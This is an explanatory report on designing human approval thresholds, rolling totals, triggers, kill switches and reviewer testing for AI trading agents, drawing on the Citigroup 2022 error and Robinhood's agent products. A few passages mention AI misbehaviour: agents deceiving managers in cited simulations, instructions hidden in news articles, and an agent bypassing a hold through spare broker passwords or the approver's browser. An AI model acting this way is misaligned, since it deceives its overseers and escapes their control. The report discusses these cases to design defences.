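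Researchers still disagree about whether a power law is the right description. After critics found no power law in three London stocks, Stanley analysed the 262 largest in *On the Origin of Power-Law Fluctuations in Stock Prices* and again found an exponent of about 1.5. *Econophysics* (2009) reports no consensus on a model of order sizes and describes wide variation between products and markets as plausible. *Limit Order Books* (2010) describes a study of two Nasdaq stocks in which a power law fitted limit orders (orders to trade only at a given price or better) rather poorly. The average exponent was about 1, where the formula for dollar value breaks down.

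A bigger problem for the example is that a power law may describe only the largest trades. *Size matters* examined the value traded in 15-minute periods and could fit a power law to only the top 5–10% of them. Data on US trades in 2023, in *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)* (2026), also suggest this. Trades of 100 shares or more typically made up only 21% to 45% of all trades, depending on the stock, but 86% to 95% of the volume. In the illustrative example, a firm would have to review 64% to 86% of its orders to cover the same share of volume. The example therefore probably exaggerates the work that a low threshold creates.

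These studies all cover whole markets, and an agent's own orders may follow a very different pattern. A firm with a few months of order history should count how many orders would have exceeded each possible threshold. It should also check which order sizes are most common. *Stylized Facts and Market Microstructure* (2024) found that orders for German bond futures cluster at round numbers, such as multiples of 10, 50 and 100. If an agent often buys exactly 1,000 shares, a threshold of "1,000 or more" could require far more approvals than "more than 1,000".

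### Counting related orders together

The calculations so far treat every order as a separate decision, but traders routinely carry out one large decision through several smaller orders. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, call the decision the parent order and the smaller orders child orders. Traders split orders to keep costs down or hide what they know. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts*, found that about a quarter of the traders in a typical Tokyo stock split their orders, and that these traders sent about 80% of market orders (orders to trade immediately at the best available price). Maitrier and colleagues found that a parent order of up to about 1% of daily volume typically has around ten child orders.

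Ten $95,000 orders would each pass a $100,000 per-order test, although together they are worth $950,000. The agent may not be trying to evade the threshold, because splitting large orders is normal practice.

Citigroup's mistake shows how much can get past limits on individual orders. The basket contained 349 orders, and the main hard limit was $2 billion per order. The hard limits stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, but the other 291, worth about $196 billion, passed to the next system. Further controls suspended most of these, and the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The Bank of England made the same criticism in its own notice.

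A rolling total solves the problem for an approval threshold. Whenever the agent proposes an order, the software adds up the value of that order and the agent's other recent orders in the same stock and direction, including those still waiting to trade. If the total exceeds the threshold, the new order waits for approval. In the example of ten orders, the first $95,000 order goes through, but the second waits for approval because it would bring the total to $190,000.

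The number of approvals depends on how the firm treats orders after the total first reaches the threshold. If every later order also pauses, the ten orders need nine approvals. If each approval resets the total to zero, they need five. The firm can also require the agent to submit the full $950,000 plan as soon as the total reaches the threshold. One approval then covers the remaining orders, as long as they stay within an agreed total, price range and deadline. This is the best design because the approver reviews the whole plan and decides only once.

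Suppose the 20,000 daily orders in the same illustration are really 2,000 parent orders, each split into ten equal pieces. A $100,000 per-order threshold pauses 20 orders a day, but these come from only two parent orders, each worth over $1 million. If the firm applies the threshold to parent orders instead, its staff review 63 of them a day and cover 32% of the money rather than 10%. If the firm keeps a rolling total and pauses every piece after the total passes $100,000, its staff do about 285 reviews a day.

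The rolling total's window should also cover at least a full trading day. In the Tokyo data, Maitrier and colleagues found average gaps between child orders of 25 seconds for very small parent orders and 150 seconds for those worth 1% of daily volume. An agent that sends 100 orders of $9,500 at 150-second intervals spends $950,000 in just over four hours, but a five-minute window would never contain more than three of these orders, or $28,500. A one-day window would still not add together the purchases on Day 3 and Day 5 in the fictional Nvidia trade, so the firm should also require approval when an order would take its whole position in a stock above a set size.

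An approval rule needs separate totals for each stock, account and strategy, because related orders can differ in stock or account. A total for each stock, taken across all accounts, catches two agents buying the same shares. A total for each account catches an agent that spreads its money over 50 stocks. A total for each strategy catches one set of instructions making the same trade for 30 customers. Each total needs its own threshold, since an account normally trades far more in a day than it does in any one stock. The account total should add purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. Otherwise an agent could buy and sell $90,000 of shares all day while its total stayed close to zero.

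Some Tokyo traders use several server identities, which Sato and Kanazawa combined when one identity cancelled an order that another had submitted. They warn that their method can also merge orders from different clients into one apparent parent order. A trading firm could make the same mistake when linking accounts and send its approvers groups of unrelated orders. It can largely avoid this by having the agent attach a parent-order number to every order and checking those numbers against the rolling totals.

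### Small trades on inside information

The main objection to a size threshold is that it misses small unlawful trades. Insider trading law has no minimum trade size. As Skadden explains, a violation generally requires a purchase or sale on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty and with scienter. A $5,000 trade can meet all these conditions.

In the illustrative example, a $10,000 threshold sends 3.2% of orders to a person. If unlawful trades are similar in size to other trades, the approver never sees about 97% of them, or 99.9% with a $100,000 threshold.

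Manabat's proposal to have a person approve every action would avoid this problem, and it might suit an agent that makes five trades a day. But for an agent that places 20,000 orders a day, approvals would take 1,000 hours of work daily at three minutes each. The approver might still miss the unlawful trade, because an order to buy $5,000 of a well-known stock looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know that a merger is coming.

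A better approach is to keep the size threshold and add triggers that send smaller trades to a person for other reasons. The most useful triggers are based on what the agent has read. Some US courts require proof that a trader used inside information, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it. The SEC's Rule 10b5-1 takes the latter view. A firm can check which documents its agent opened without relying on the agent's explanation for the trade.

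Skadden recommends that firms keep an inventory of restricted data that records each data set's source, its permitted uses, the securities affected, which people and systems can access it, and the date the firm received it. The firm can use this inventory to maintain a restricted list. If the agent has had access to confidential information about a company, the software should reject its orders in that company's securities rather than send them to an approver, who might approve them.

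Orders in related companies are harder to judge and are better suited to approval. In "shadow trading", someone uses inside information about one company to trade in another whose share price tends to move with it. Manabat cites *SEC v. Panuwat*, in which a court found insider trading although the defendant had not traded his own employer's stock. A firm could send an order to an approver if the agent has recently read confidential information about a competitor, supplier or customer of the company whose stock it would trade. Skadden suggests paying closer attention to recently received information, because old information is less likely to remain material. It also warns that agents may put data from several deals into a shared knowledge base, which lets a model connect facts that the firm meant to keep apart. If agents share a knowledge base in this way, the approval trigger has to cover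 everything in it.

Other triggers detect unusual behaviour, such as an agent's first trade in a company or type of instrument, or a trade placed minutes after the agent received an internal message. The SEC has used similar clues against people. Fortune (2022) describes a case against the former controller of CEB and his brother-in-law. The SEC cited purchases of "highly speculative" options before a takeover, improbable success at risky trades, how the brother-in-law paid for them, and the timing of contacts between the two men. Fortune presents the case as an example of how weak such circumstantial evidence can be. These patterns justify a closer look before a trade, but they don't prove that the trade is illegal.

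Trades before earnings reports and trades before mergers need different checks. Companies publish the dates of their earnings reports, so the software can pause any order in the days before one. Outsiders usually don't know about a merger in advance, so the approver can't check for one on a calendar. After a merger is announced, the firm should review all of its agents' trades in both companies over the previous weeks, including the smallest. The review comes too late to stop those trades, but it may keep an agent from repeating them.

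Triggers also produce false alarms. Suppose one order in 100,000 is unlawful, and the triggers flag 1% of all orders and half of the unlawful ones. At 20,000 orders a day, staff would review 200 extra orders daily and see one unlawful order for every 2,000 flags, or about one every two weeks. These figures are invented, but any rare offence causes the same problem. Firms can reduce flags by combining triggers, for example by pausing a small order only if the agent has never traded the stock before and an earnings report is due within a week.

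Even with triggers, a firm will miss a tip that nobody has recorded as confidential if the trade otherwise looks ordinary. A size threshold still limits how much money an agent can commit before a person looks at the trade.

### Choosing, testing and revising the threshold

A firm can set its threshold in the following order.

1. Collect several months of the agent's orders and group them into parent orders. If the agent is new, use simulated trading, and require approval for every real order in the first weeks.
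2. Decide how much the firm can afford to lose on one decision that nobody has reviewed, and divide it by a plausible bad price move. If the firm can accept a loss of $15,000 and the stock could fall by 15% before anyone reacts, the threshold is $100,000. For a stock that could fall by 30%, it is $50,000.
3. Count how many parent orders would have exceeded that figure on an average day and on the busiest day. If staff could not have reviewed them all, the firm should hire more reviewers or let the agent trade less. Raising the threshold to suit the staff would mean accepting a loss that the firm has just decided it cannot afford.
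4. Add the percentage of daily volume, the rolling totals and the triggers, then count the reviews again, since each of these adds to the workload.
5. Test the system with deliberate mistakes. These should include an extra zero, dollars entered as shares, a missing price, a large order split into 100 pieces, and an option sale that brings in little money but could lose a lot. The system should pause or reject every one of them.
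6. Review the threshold on a fixed schedule, and also whenever the model version changes, the market becomes much more volatile or the agent starts trading something new. Check for a cluster of orders just below the threshold, which may mean that the agent has adapted to it.

Temporary changes to a limit need an expiry date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the limit to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. According to the FCA, nobody reviewed the limit again until after the error in May 2022, and the 5% setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the error.

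## Running the approval and measuring whether reviewers catch bad trades

An order that exceeds the approval threshold waits in the firm's order system until a person decides what to do with it. Good software can make this wait very difficult for the agent to bypass. Getting reviewers to notice bad orders is much harder than enforcing the wait, and most of the evidence on how well they do it is discouraging.

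### From proposal to decision

The agent first sends the order system a proposal with the account, stock, direction, quantity, worst acceptable price and parent-order number. The system saves a fixed copy, so the agent can't alter the terms while someone is reading them. In the fictional Nvidia trade, the Day 5 proposal might be to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $200.50.

Software then checks the proposal against the hard limits and the restricted list, so that nobody spends time reviewing an order they have no power to release. Next, it calculates the order's value, adds it to the rolling totals and compares the results with the thresholds and triggers. It then rejects the order, sends it or, as with the Day 5 order, holds it. It also stores the result of each check, with the price and limits used.

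A firm could try to get the same effect by telling the agent in its prompt to ask before buying more than $150,000 of shares. This costs nothing, but it only makes the agent more likely to ask. The model may lose track of the rule in a long session, miscalculate the order's value or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a news article. In simulations by Onyame and colleagues, teams of agents often deceived their managers even when their instructions stressed compliance.

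The hold therefore belongs in the order system. The agent can propose orders but not send them, and the system releases a held order only if an approver has approved its exact terms from their own login. Each approval works once, and changing an order from 1,000 shares to 1,500 requires a new proposal. The firm must also block every other route to the market, because an agent that can find a spare broker password or operate the approver's browser could trade without a person's approval.

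Controls in an order system can fail too. In 2021, Citigroup's London arm switched off a check that duplicated one in another system, and a software bug disabled several other controls along with it. According to the Bank of England, the firm then generated more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped them. The monitoring team received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that would have sent it. A firm should test its hold after every change to the order system by proposing an oversized order and confirming that the hold stops it.

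**Who may approve.** The trader who runs the agent can decide fastest and knows the strategy, but may earn a bonus from the agent's profits. Someone in the risk department has less reason to want the trade, but usually knows less about it. One workable arrangement is to let the trader approve orders up to a second, higher threshold and have someone outside the desk approve larger ones. The firm can also assign approvers by type of order. After an error in 2018, Citigroup required its traders to get a senior desk head's approval before placing orders without a price limit.

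Approvers should not be able to change the threshold themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to a size limit in a system that quotes prices to clients. A committee was supposed to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know that.

**What the approver sees.** Ren and colleagues propose that nobody should sign off any stage of a trade on the agent's own account alone, and that each stage should have at least one source of evidence outside the agent's control. For the Day 5 order, the screen could show:

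- the reason the system held the order;
- its dollar value, calculated from an independent price;
- the current position and cash, taken from the broker;
- the order's size compared with the stock's daily volume and the agent's usual orders;
- the loss on the resulting position if the stock fell by 10%;
- the documents the agent used, with links to the original sources.

The approver can read the agent's rationale last, since a fluent explanation may influence how they read everything after it. The agent's track record is more useful than its stated confidence. In the fictional trade, the agent states 90% confidence, but its earlier calls at that level were right only 60% of the time.

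Reviewers also need to see related orders together. In 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first 2 million shares without a price limit. They found the rejected sale after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring screen did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

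**The decision.** The approver can release, change or refuse the order, or let it expire.

| Outcome | What the order system does | What the firm records |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Checks the price and limits again, then sends the order | The approver, the time, the reason and the screen as the approver saw it |
| Change | Treats the new terms as a new proposal and repeats every check | Both sets of terms and who changed them |
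| Refuse | Cancels the order and blocks similar proposals for a set period | The approver and the reason |
| Expire | Cancels the order at the deadline | Who received the request and whether anyone opened it |

An order should never go through because nobody answered the approval request. Otherwise the hold only delays orders, and the agent's worst order could reach the market while the approver is away. Cancelling an order that would have reduced the firm's risk leaves the firm exposed, so the system should pass an unanswered request to a deputy well before the deadline.

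The firm should keep each reviewer's decision with the rest of the order's record. Ren and colleagues want the record to show who approved, overrode or escalated an order, and why. Human intervention ranks eighth among their ten kinds of evidence by how often existing studies record it. The time an approver spends on the screen is also worth storing, because a long series of two-second approvals suggests that nobody is reading the evidence.

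### Robinhood's approval switch

Robinhood's Agentic Trading applies this procedure to retail customers. It launched on 27 May 2026 for customers who already had an AI agent from another company. The customer puts money into a separate account, receives a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only in that account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says it can read positions, balances and order history in all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

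On 29 September, Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, which are built into its app. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that millions of users will be able to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood says on its product page that its Trade Approvals setting, which is on by default, lets customers review each trade before the agent places it. Finder, a financial comparison site, says in a guide that this default applies specifically to the agents in the app.

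Customers can turn approvals off. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* describes what happens then, but it covered employees who tested the built-in agent before its release, and the public terms may differ. With approvals off, the agent may submit trades without further review. Customers can also set up automations that run as often as once a minute, or up to 390 times in a US trading day, and can keep trading until the customer pauses or deletes them. Turning approvals back on stops new orders from going out without review but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

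Robinhood describes Trade Approvals as an on-off switch, with no dollar amount below which trades go through without approval. A customer who tires of approving $20 purchases can therefore only turn approvals off for every trade, including $20,000 ones. Robinhood's credit card for AI agents has a spending limit that only the customer controls, plus optional approval of each purchase. A similar limit for trades would give customers an approval threshold. For now, the main limit on their losses is the money in the separate account, and they can lose more than that if they trade with borrowed money.

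The protection looks weaker for agents from other companies. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. It cautions that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Whether the agent pauses therefore depends on its instructions. A hold in the order system avoids this dependence.

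Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk" for the agent's orders, and the company states that it does not supervise or audit third-party agents. Placing the risk on the customer is harder to defend for the built-in agents, since Robinhood provides their tools and interface and decides which models to offer. The test agreement still made employees responsible for every trade placed while approvals were off. Such terms can shift losses from the broker to the customer, but they don't release the broker from the market access rule.

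Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information. Some appeared to use them mainly for research. Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had such accounts by the end of September, or about one in 185 of July's customer total. These figures don't show how many customers leave approvals on or how carefully they read a trade before approving it.

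Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists agent products from other brokers, launched by Public in March and by SoFi and Coinbase in June. Interactive Brokers, whose customers have long connected their own trading software, offers something closer to an approval threshold. Customers can set a maximum order size and value in its desktop platform, which warns them about any order above those limits. They can also tick a box that lets orders from their software bypass the warnings so, as at Robinhood, customers can switch off the check that protects them.

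### What a wait costs

The price can move while an order waits. If price moves are independent from one minute to the next and all of a day's volatility occurs during the 390-minute US trading day, the typical size of the change is:

standard deviation = order value × daily volatility × √(minutes waited ÷ 390)

For a $1 million order in a stock with 2% daily volatility, price changes during a five-minute wait have a standard deviation of about $2,260 in the order's value. The figure is about $1,010 for one minute and about $5,550 for half an hour. It is higher just after the market opens or when news breaks, which is also when an approver may most want extra time.

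These amounts measure risk rather than average cost, since the price may move in the firm's favour. Across 20 independent orders of this size, the gains and losses partly cancel out, and the combined standard deviation is about $10,100 on $20 million of trades.

Waiting for approval costs money on average when the reason for a trade goes stale. Suppose an agent expects to earn 0.3%, or $3,000, on the $1 million order, but half of the remaining gain disappears every ten minutes. A five-minute wait then costs about $880. If 2 orders in every 1,000 are bad and approvers catch 60% of them, 1,000 reviews stop 1.2 bad orders and cost $880,000 in lost gains. Each catch would have to save about $730,000, nearly three quarters of the order's value, to justify the delay. Approval makes little sense for a strategy this fast. If an agent buys shares to hold for several months, a five-minute wait costs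 almost nothing on average.

A maximum price limits the damage from waiting but biases which orders trade. The Day 5 order would not trade if Nvidia rose above $200.50 during the review, but it would still trade if bad news pushed the price down. The approver should therefore see any large price move since the proposal, in either direction.

Orders also wait in a queue before they are reviewed. At three minutes each, 400 reviews take 20 hours a day, slightly more than three people can manage during trading hours. If orders arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.8 minutes with four reviewers. Including the review, the average delay is almost five minutes. A fifth reviewer cuts the average wait in the queue to 24 seconds. Approvers can further reduce the cost of delay by taking urgent orders first.

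### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Human review also failed at Citigroup in May 2022, when a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered a basket of orders worth $444 billion. That day, a UK bank holiday, a tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the order system.

At 08:56, a pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, 65 from hard limits and 646 from soft limits. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the warning about the basket's total value, which contained no figure, was at the bottom of the list. The trader could cancel the whole basket or click "Override soft warnings", and did not have to read the list first. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once.

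The hard limits removed 58 orders without the trader's attention, but the system let the trader continue with the rest. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

That second click is the most troubling part of the case for anyone designing an approval screen, because the confirmation showed a correct and absurdly large number, unlike the field the trader had checked earlier. The FCA also found that other fields on the order screen showed the basket's true value. A system that has just blocked 58 orders in a basket for being too large should also hold the rest of the basket.

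The people monitoring the orders also missed the error. The team that normally did this was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not realise that Citigroup's own orders might be involved. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

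The trader found the mistake at 09:07 in a separate system that tracked the desk's positions. The system should have shown a $1.075 billion bet on rising prices, but it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the remaining orders three minutes later, after several attempts. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost money on the trades, and the two UK regulators also fined it £61.6 million for failings in its controls.

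There were earlier signs that traders did not take the pop-up seriously. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed one of its warnings, sent a faulty set of orders and later explained that traders saw the pop-up often. That year, internal auditors also reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft limits in the order system were appropriate. The FCA criticised the pop-up's design because good warnings make traders pause and reflect. Within two weeks of the 2022 error, Citigroup added hard limits of $4 billion per basket and 95% of a stock's average daily volume per order. It also cut the hard limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million.

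The comparison with AI approvals is imperfect because the trader was checking their own order and expected to see 58 million, whereas a separate approver would not have. But an approver who handles hundreds of routine requests can develop the same habit of clicking through them.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

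An approver may make both kinds of mistake. They might accept an agent's false claim about a company, much as participants followed the aid's bad advice, or miss a problem because no trigger has fired, much as participants missed events the aid didn't announce. The experiment used students and a simple task, so its percentages may not apply to professional traders.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 with a search task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Bad trades may be rarer still. If 2 in every 1,000 orders sent for approval were bad, an approver who handles 100 requests a day would see one bad order every five working days on average.

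Data from coding agents show how people respond to frequent requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. In a separate analysis, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble works less well in trading, because a firm can't undo a completed trade the way a programmer can usually undo a change to a file.

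To judge reviewers, a firm needs to know how many bad orders they catch and how many good ones they stop. A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless, since most requests may deserve approval.

### Twenty-five good orders stopped for each bad one caught

Suppose reviewers handle 400 orders a day, of which 2 in every 1,000 are bad. They catch 60% of the bad orders and mistakenly stop 3% of the good ones. The average day then looks like this:

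| | Bad orders | Good orders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.48 | 11.98 |
| Released | 0.32 | 387.22 |

The reviewers stop about 25 good orders for each bad one they catch. They catch a bad order roughly every two days and release one roughly every three days. At three minutes per review, they spend about 42 hours reviewing orders for each bad one they catch.

These reviewers make the right decision on 96.9% of orders. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.8% of the time, because so few orders are bad. A firm that rewarded overall accuracy, or penalised reviewers for delaying good trades, would encourage them to approve everything.

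The reviews may still be worthwhile. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, the labour for each catch costs about $4,200. If each good order they stop loses the firm $500, mistaken refusals add another $12,500 per catch. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, the reviews pay for themselves if the average bad order would lose more than about $17,000. A duplicate order in a liquid stock might cost less than that, but an order with an extra zero could cost far more.

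The firm cannot look up the 60% catch rate, because it can count the bad orders its reviewers refuse but may never discover some of those they release, especially if an order based on false information happens to make money. It also needs to check refusals, since a reviewer can refuse a good order for a reason that sounds sensible.

### Ways to improve the catch rate

Giving reviewers fewer orders helps most if the remaining ones are more likely to be bad. Suppose the firm cuts its daily reviews from 400 to 100 by removing triggers that rarely find anything and combining child orders into single plans. If the number of bad orders under review falls only from 0.8 to 0.7 a day, reviewers with the same skill would stop about seven good orders for each bad one they caught. They would catch slightly fewer bad orders, 0.42 a day instead of 0.48, unless the extra time improved their judgement. The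 baggage experiment gives some reason to think they would do better, because bad orders would make up a larger share of what they see. By contrast, the hundreds of warnings in Citigroup's pop-up made it easy to ignore all of them.

A firm can also plant test orders, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. The order system generates a bad order, presents it like any other and discards it whatever the reviewer decides. It must keep these orders out of the firm's positions and the agent's memory, and mark them in the archive so that nobody mistakes them for real proposals. Reviewers should know that tests occur but not when they will occur.

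Four tests a day would give the firm 100 results in five weeks. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 test orders, the true catch rate for such orders would probably be between 50% and 70%. Collecting 100 real bad orders would take about six months, even if the firm discovered every one. The tests also raise the share of bad orders in the queue from 0.2% to about 1.2%. The tests need to vary in difficulty, because reviewers who spot every extra zero may still miss an altered headline or a purchase that relies on a confidential document.

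The evidence for planted tests comes mainly from visual search. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets failed. Short practice periods helped, as long as targets were common during them and people learned immediately whether they had been right. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at distinguishing targets from other items, so a firm that uses this method should expect its reviewers to stop more good orders too. It should show reviewers the answer as soon as they decide on a test order.

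Adding a second reviewer would raise the share of bad orders caught from 60% to 84% if each reviewer catches 60% alone, their mistakes are independent, and either can refuse an order. The pair would also stop 5.9% of good orders, or about 35 for each bad one caught, and need up to twice as many hours.

Real pairs may do much worse than that. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared two-person crews with people working alone, again in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its incorrect instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow incorrect instructions, but no less likely to miss unannounced events.

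A second approver who can see that a colleague has clicked "approve" may add little scrutiny. The two should decide separately, and the second should start from the broker's records and the original news sources instead of the first reviewer's notes. Because a second reviewer is expensive, firms should probably require two approvals only for their largest orders, and use planted tests to check whether two reviewers catch more bad trades than one.

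## Limiting trades that no person can review in time

Some orders become useless if they wait even a minute for approval. A firm can let the agent place these orders without approval, within limits that software enforces, and have people approve changes to the agent instead of each trade.

### Orders that cannot wait

A market maker continually offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose an agent offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. If the share's daily volatility is 2%, its price typically moves about 17.5 cents during a three-minute approval, almost nine times the gap. Faster traders would accept only the offers that had become too generous, so the agent would lose money on most of its trades.

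A hedge has to change as quickly as the position it protects. A firm that has sold call options on 10,000 shares might hold 3,000 shares to offset them. If the share price jumps and the options start to behave like 5,000 shares, the agent needs to buy another 2,000. Every further $1 rise while that order waits for review costs the firm about $2,000.

Holding a sale for review can raise a firm's risk because, unlike a delayed purchase, which leaves the firm with cash, it leaves the firm with shares it wants to sell. A $1 million position that falls by 0.5% a minute loses about $25,000 during a five-minute review. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent whose size limits never block orders that close an option position, because a check that can trap the operator in a position "is itself a hazard".

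An exemption for such orders should depend on how the order changes the firm's exposure, regardless of how the agent labels it. For a sale, the software can check the broker's records and subtract any pending sales from the holding. If the broker shows 1,000 shares and 400 are already in pending sell orders, the agent can sell up to 600 without approval. For a hedge, the software has to recalculate the combined position under several large price moves and release the order only if the worst loss shrinks. Citigroup's mistaken basket order in 2022 would have failed this test, even though the trader intended it as a hedge.

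### Controls that need no approver

Six controls can take the place of approval. A firm needs several of them, because each has a large gap.

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through | How to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped account | Losses beyond the money in the account, if the agent can't borrow, sell short or sell options | The loss of everything in the account | Deposit only what the owner can afford to lose |
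| Hard limit on position | Too much money in one stock or group of stocks | Repeated losses on small positions | Divide the affordable loss by a plausible overnight fall |
| Hard limit on loss | Further trading after heavy losses | The losses so far, and any later fall in open positions | Place it above ordinary daily swings and below a loss that would harm the firm |
| Hard limit on order rate | Faulty software that sends thousands of orders | A few very large mistakes | Start slightly above the busiest legitimate minute on record |
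| Kill switch | New orders and any that have not yet traded | Completed trades and open positions | Keep it outside the agent's software, name who may use it and test it regularly |
| Review of a sample | Repetition of a mistake that reviewers find | Every mistake the first time | Combine random orders with the largest losses and most unusual trades |

Robinhood's separate account for agents caps an agent's losses, but the cap is firm only if the agent trades with the cash in the account. A short seller sells borrowed shares and must buy them back, so its losses grow as the price rises and can exceed the cap.

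A firm that can afford to lose $50,000 on one stock, and wants to allow for a 25% overnight fall, would set its position limit at $200,000. It also needs a combined limit for related stocks. Positions of $200,000 in each of ten chipmakers would all be within the individual limit, but a 25% fall across the industry would cost the firm $500,000.

If an account's daily results followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, a 1% loss limit would stop the agent on about one day in six. A 3% limit would stop it about once in 740 trading days, although real markets have more extreme days than this distribution implies. A daily limit misses slow losses. An agent that lost 2.9% a day for ten days would never reach the 3% limit but would lose about a quarter of the account. The firm should therefore add a limit on losses measured from the account's highest value.

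The kill switch must work without the model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a halt independent of the model's reasoning. One popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. They also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. EU law already requires investment firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders.

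Random sampling is a slow way to find rare mistakes. If 2 in every 1,000 orders are bad, a sample of 100 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Reviewers may still fail to recognise a bad order in the sample. For a market-making agent, reviewing whole half-hours of trading makes more sense than reviewing single orders, because reviewers can learn little about the strategy from one offer to buy.

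### Whether to halt the agent or sell its positions

When an agent reaches its loss limit, the software can either halt it and leave its positions open or sell them automatically, which is called a stop-loss. Wang and Saxena compared the two in a simulated market with up to 800 agents, each holding 300 shares of a stock worth $100. The agents copied trading decisions that the researchers had measured in three 2026 language models.

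With stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 market shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the trigger. Halting agents at the same 3% loss worked far better. In one test, a crash that began outside the agents lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. Adding 400 agents that behaved like a DeepSeek model deepened the fall to 17.3%, but halting them kept it at 9.2%.

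The price in this simulation always returned towards the stock's true value, which favours holding. A real company's shares may keep falling, and a halted agent still owns them. Live trading also provides some evidence for automatic exits. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two fleets of agents that traded cryptocurrencies. About 43% of positions moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, yet almost half of those closed at a loss. Exits at preset prices recovered 0.39% per position.

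Automatic selling suits a small position in a heavily traded stock. If a position is large relative to daily volume, or if many other agents probably hold it, the firm should halt the agent and immediately call someone to decide on the sale.

A halt can also respond to the market price instead of the agent's losses. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The rule also caused false alarms. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek-style agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini-style agents 2.4 times. Loosening the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

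### Approving changes instead of trades

The main alternative to approving an agent's trades is approving changes to the agent. An agent may send 20,000 orders a day under one set of instructions, which a person has time to read carefully. EU rules already require human authorisation before a firm substantially updates a trading algorithm.

Zhang's study is a rare account of this kind of approval in practice. The AllPath agent has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. Each strategy is a readable file containing the reason for a position and the rules for buying and selling. Ordinary software, with no model, monitors prices and applies the rules. Every night, the agent reviews the day and can propose changes to its strategies.

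Software checks each proposed strategy change before it takes effect. The current strategy file must still match the one the agent started from, and the proposal must raise the version number and change only the reasoning and trading rules. The agent therefore can't switch off monitoring or give itself permission to trade without approval.

From 11 to 27 August, the operator also had to approve every change from the nightly review. The operator approved four of the agent's six proposals and vetoed the other two. The median decision took 8.8 hours, which is tolerable for a strategy change but would be too slow for a market-making order.

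Both vetoed proposals had passed every software check. Two chip stocks, TSMC and Nvidia, had risen above the prices at which the agent's rules allowed it to buy, so the agent proposed buying near the current price. One proposal would also have raised the limits on position size. The operator believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for lower prices. A check on the file's format could not have detected this disagreement about the market.

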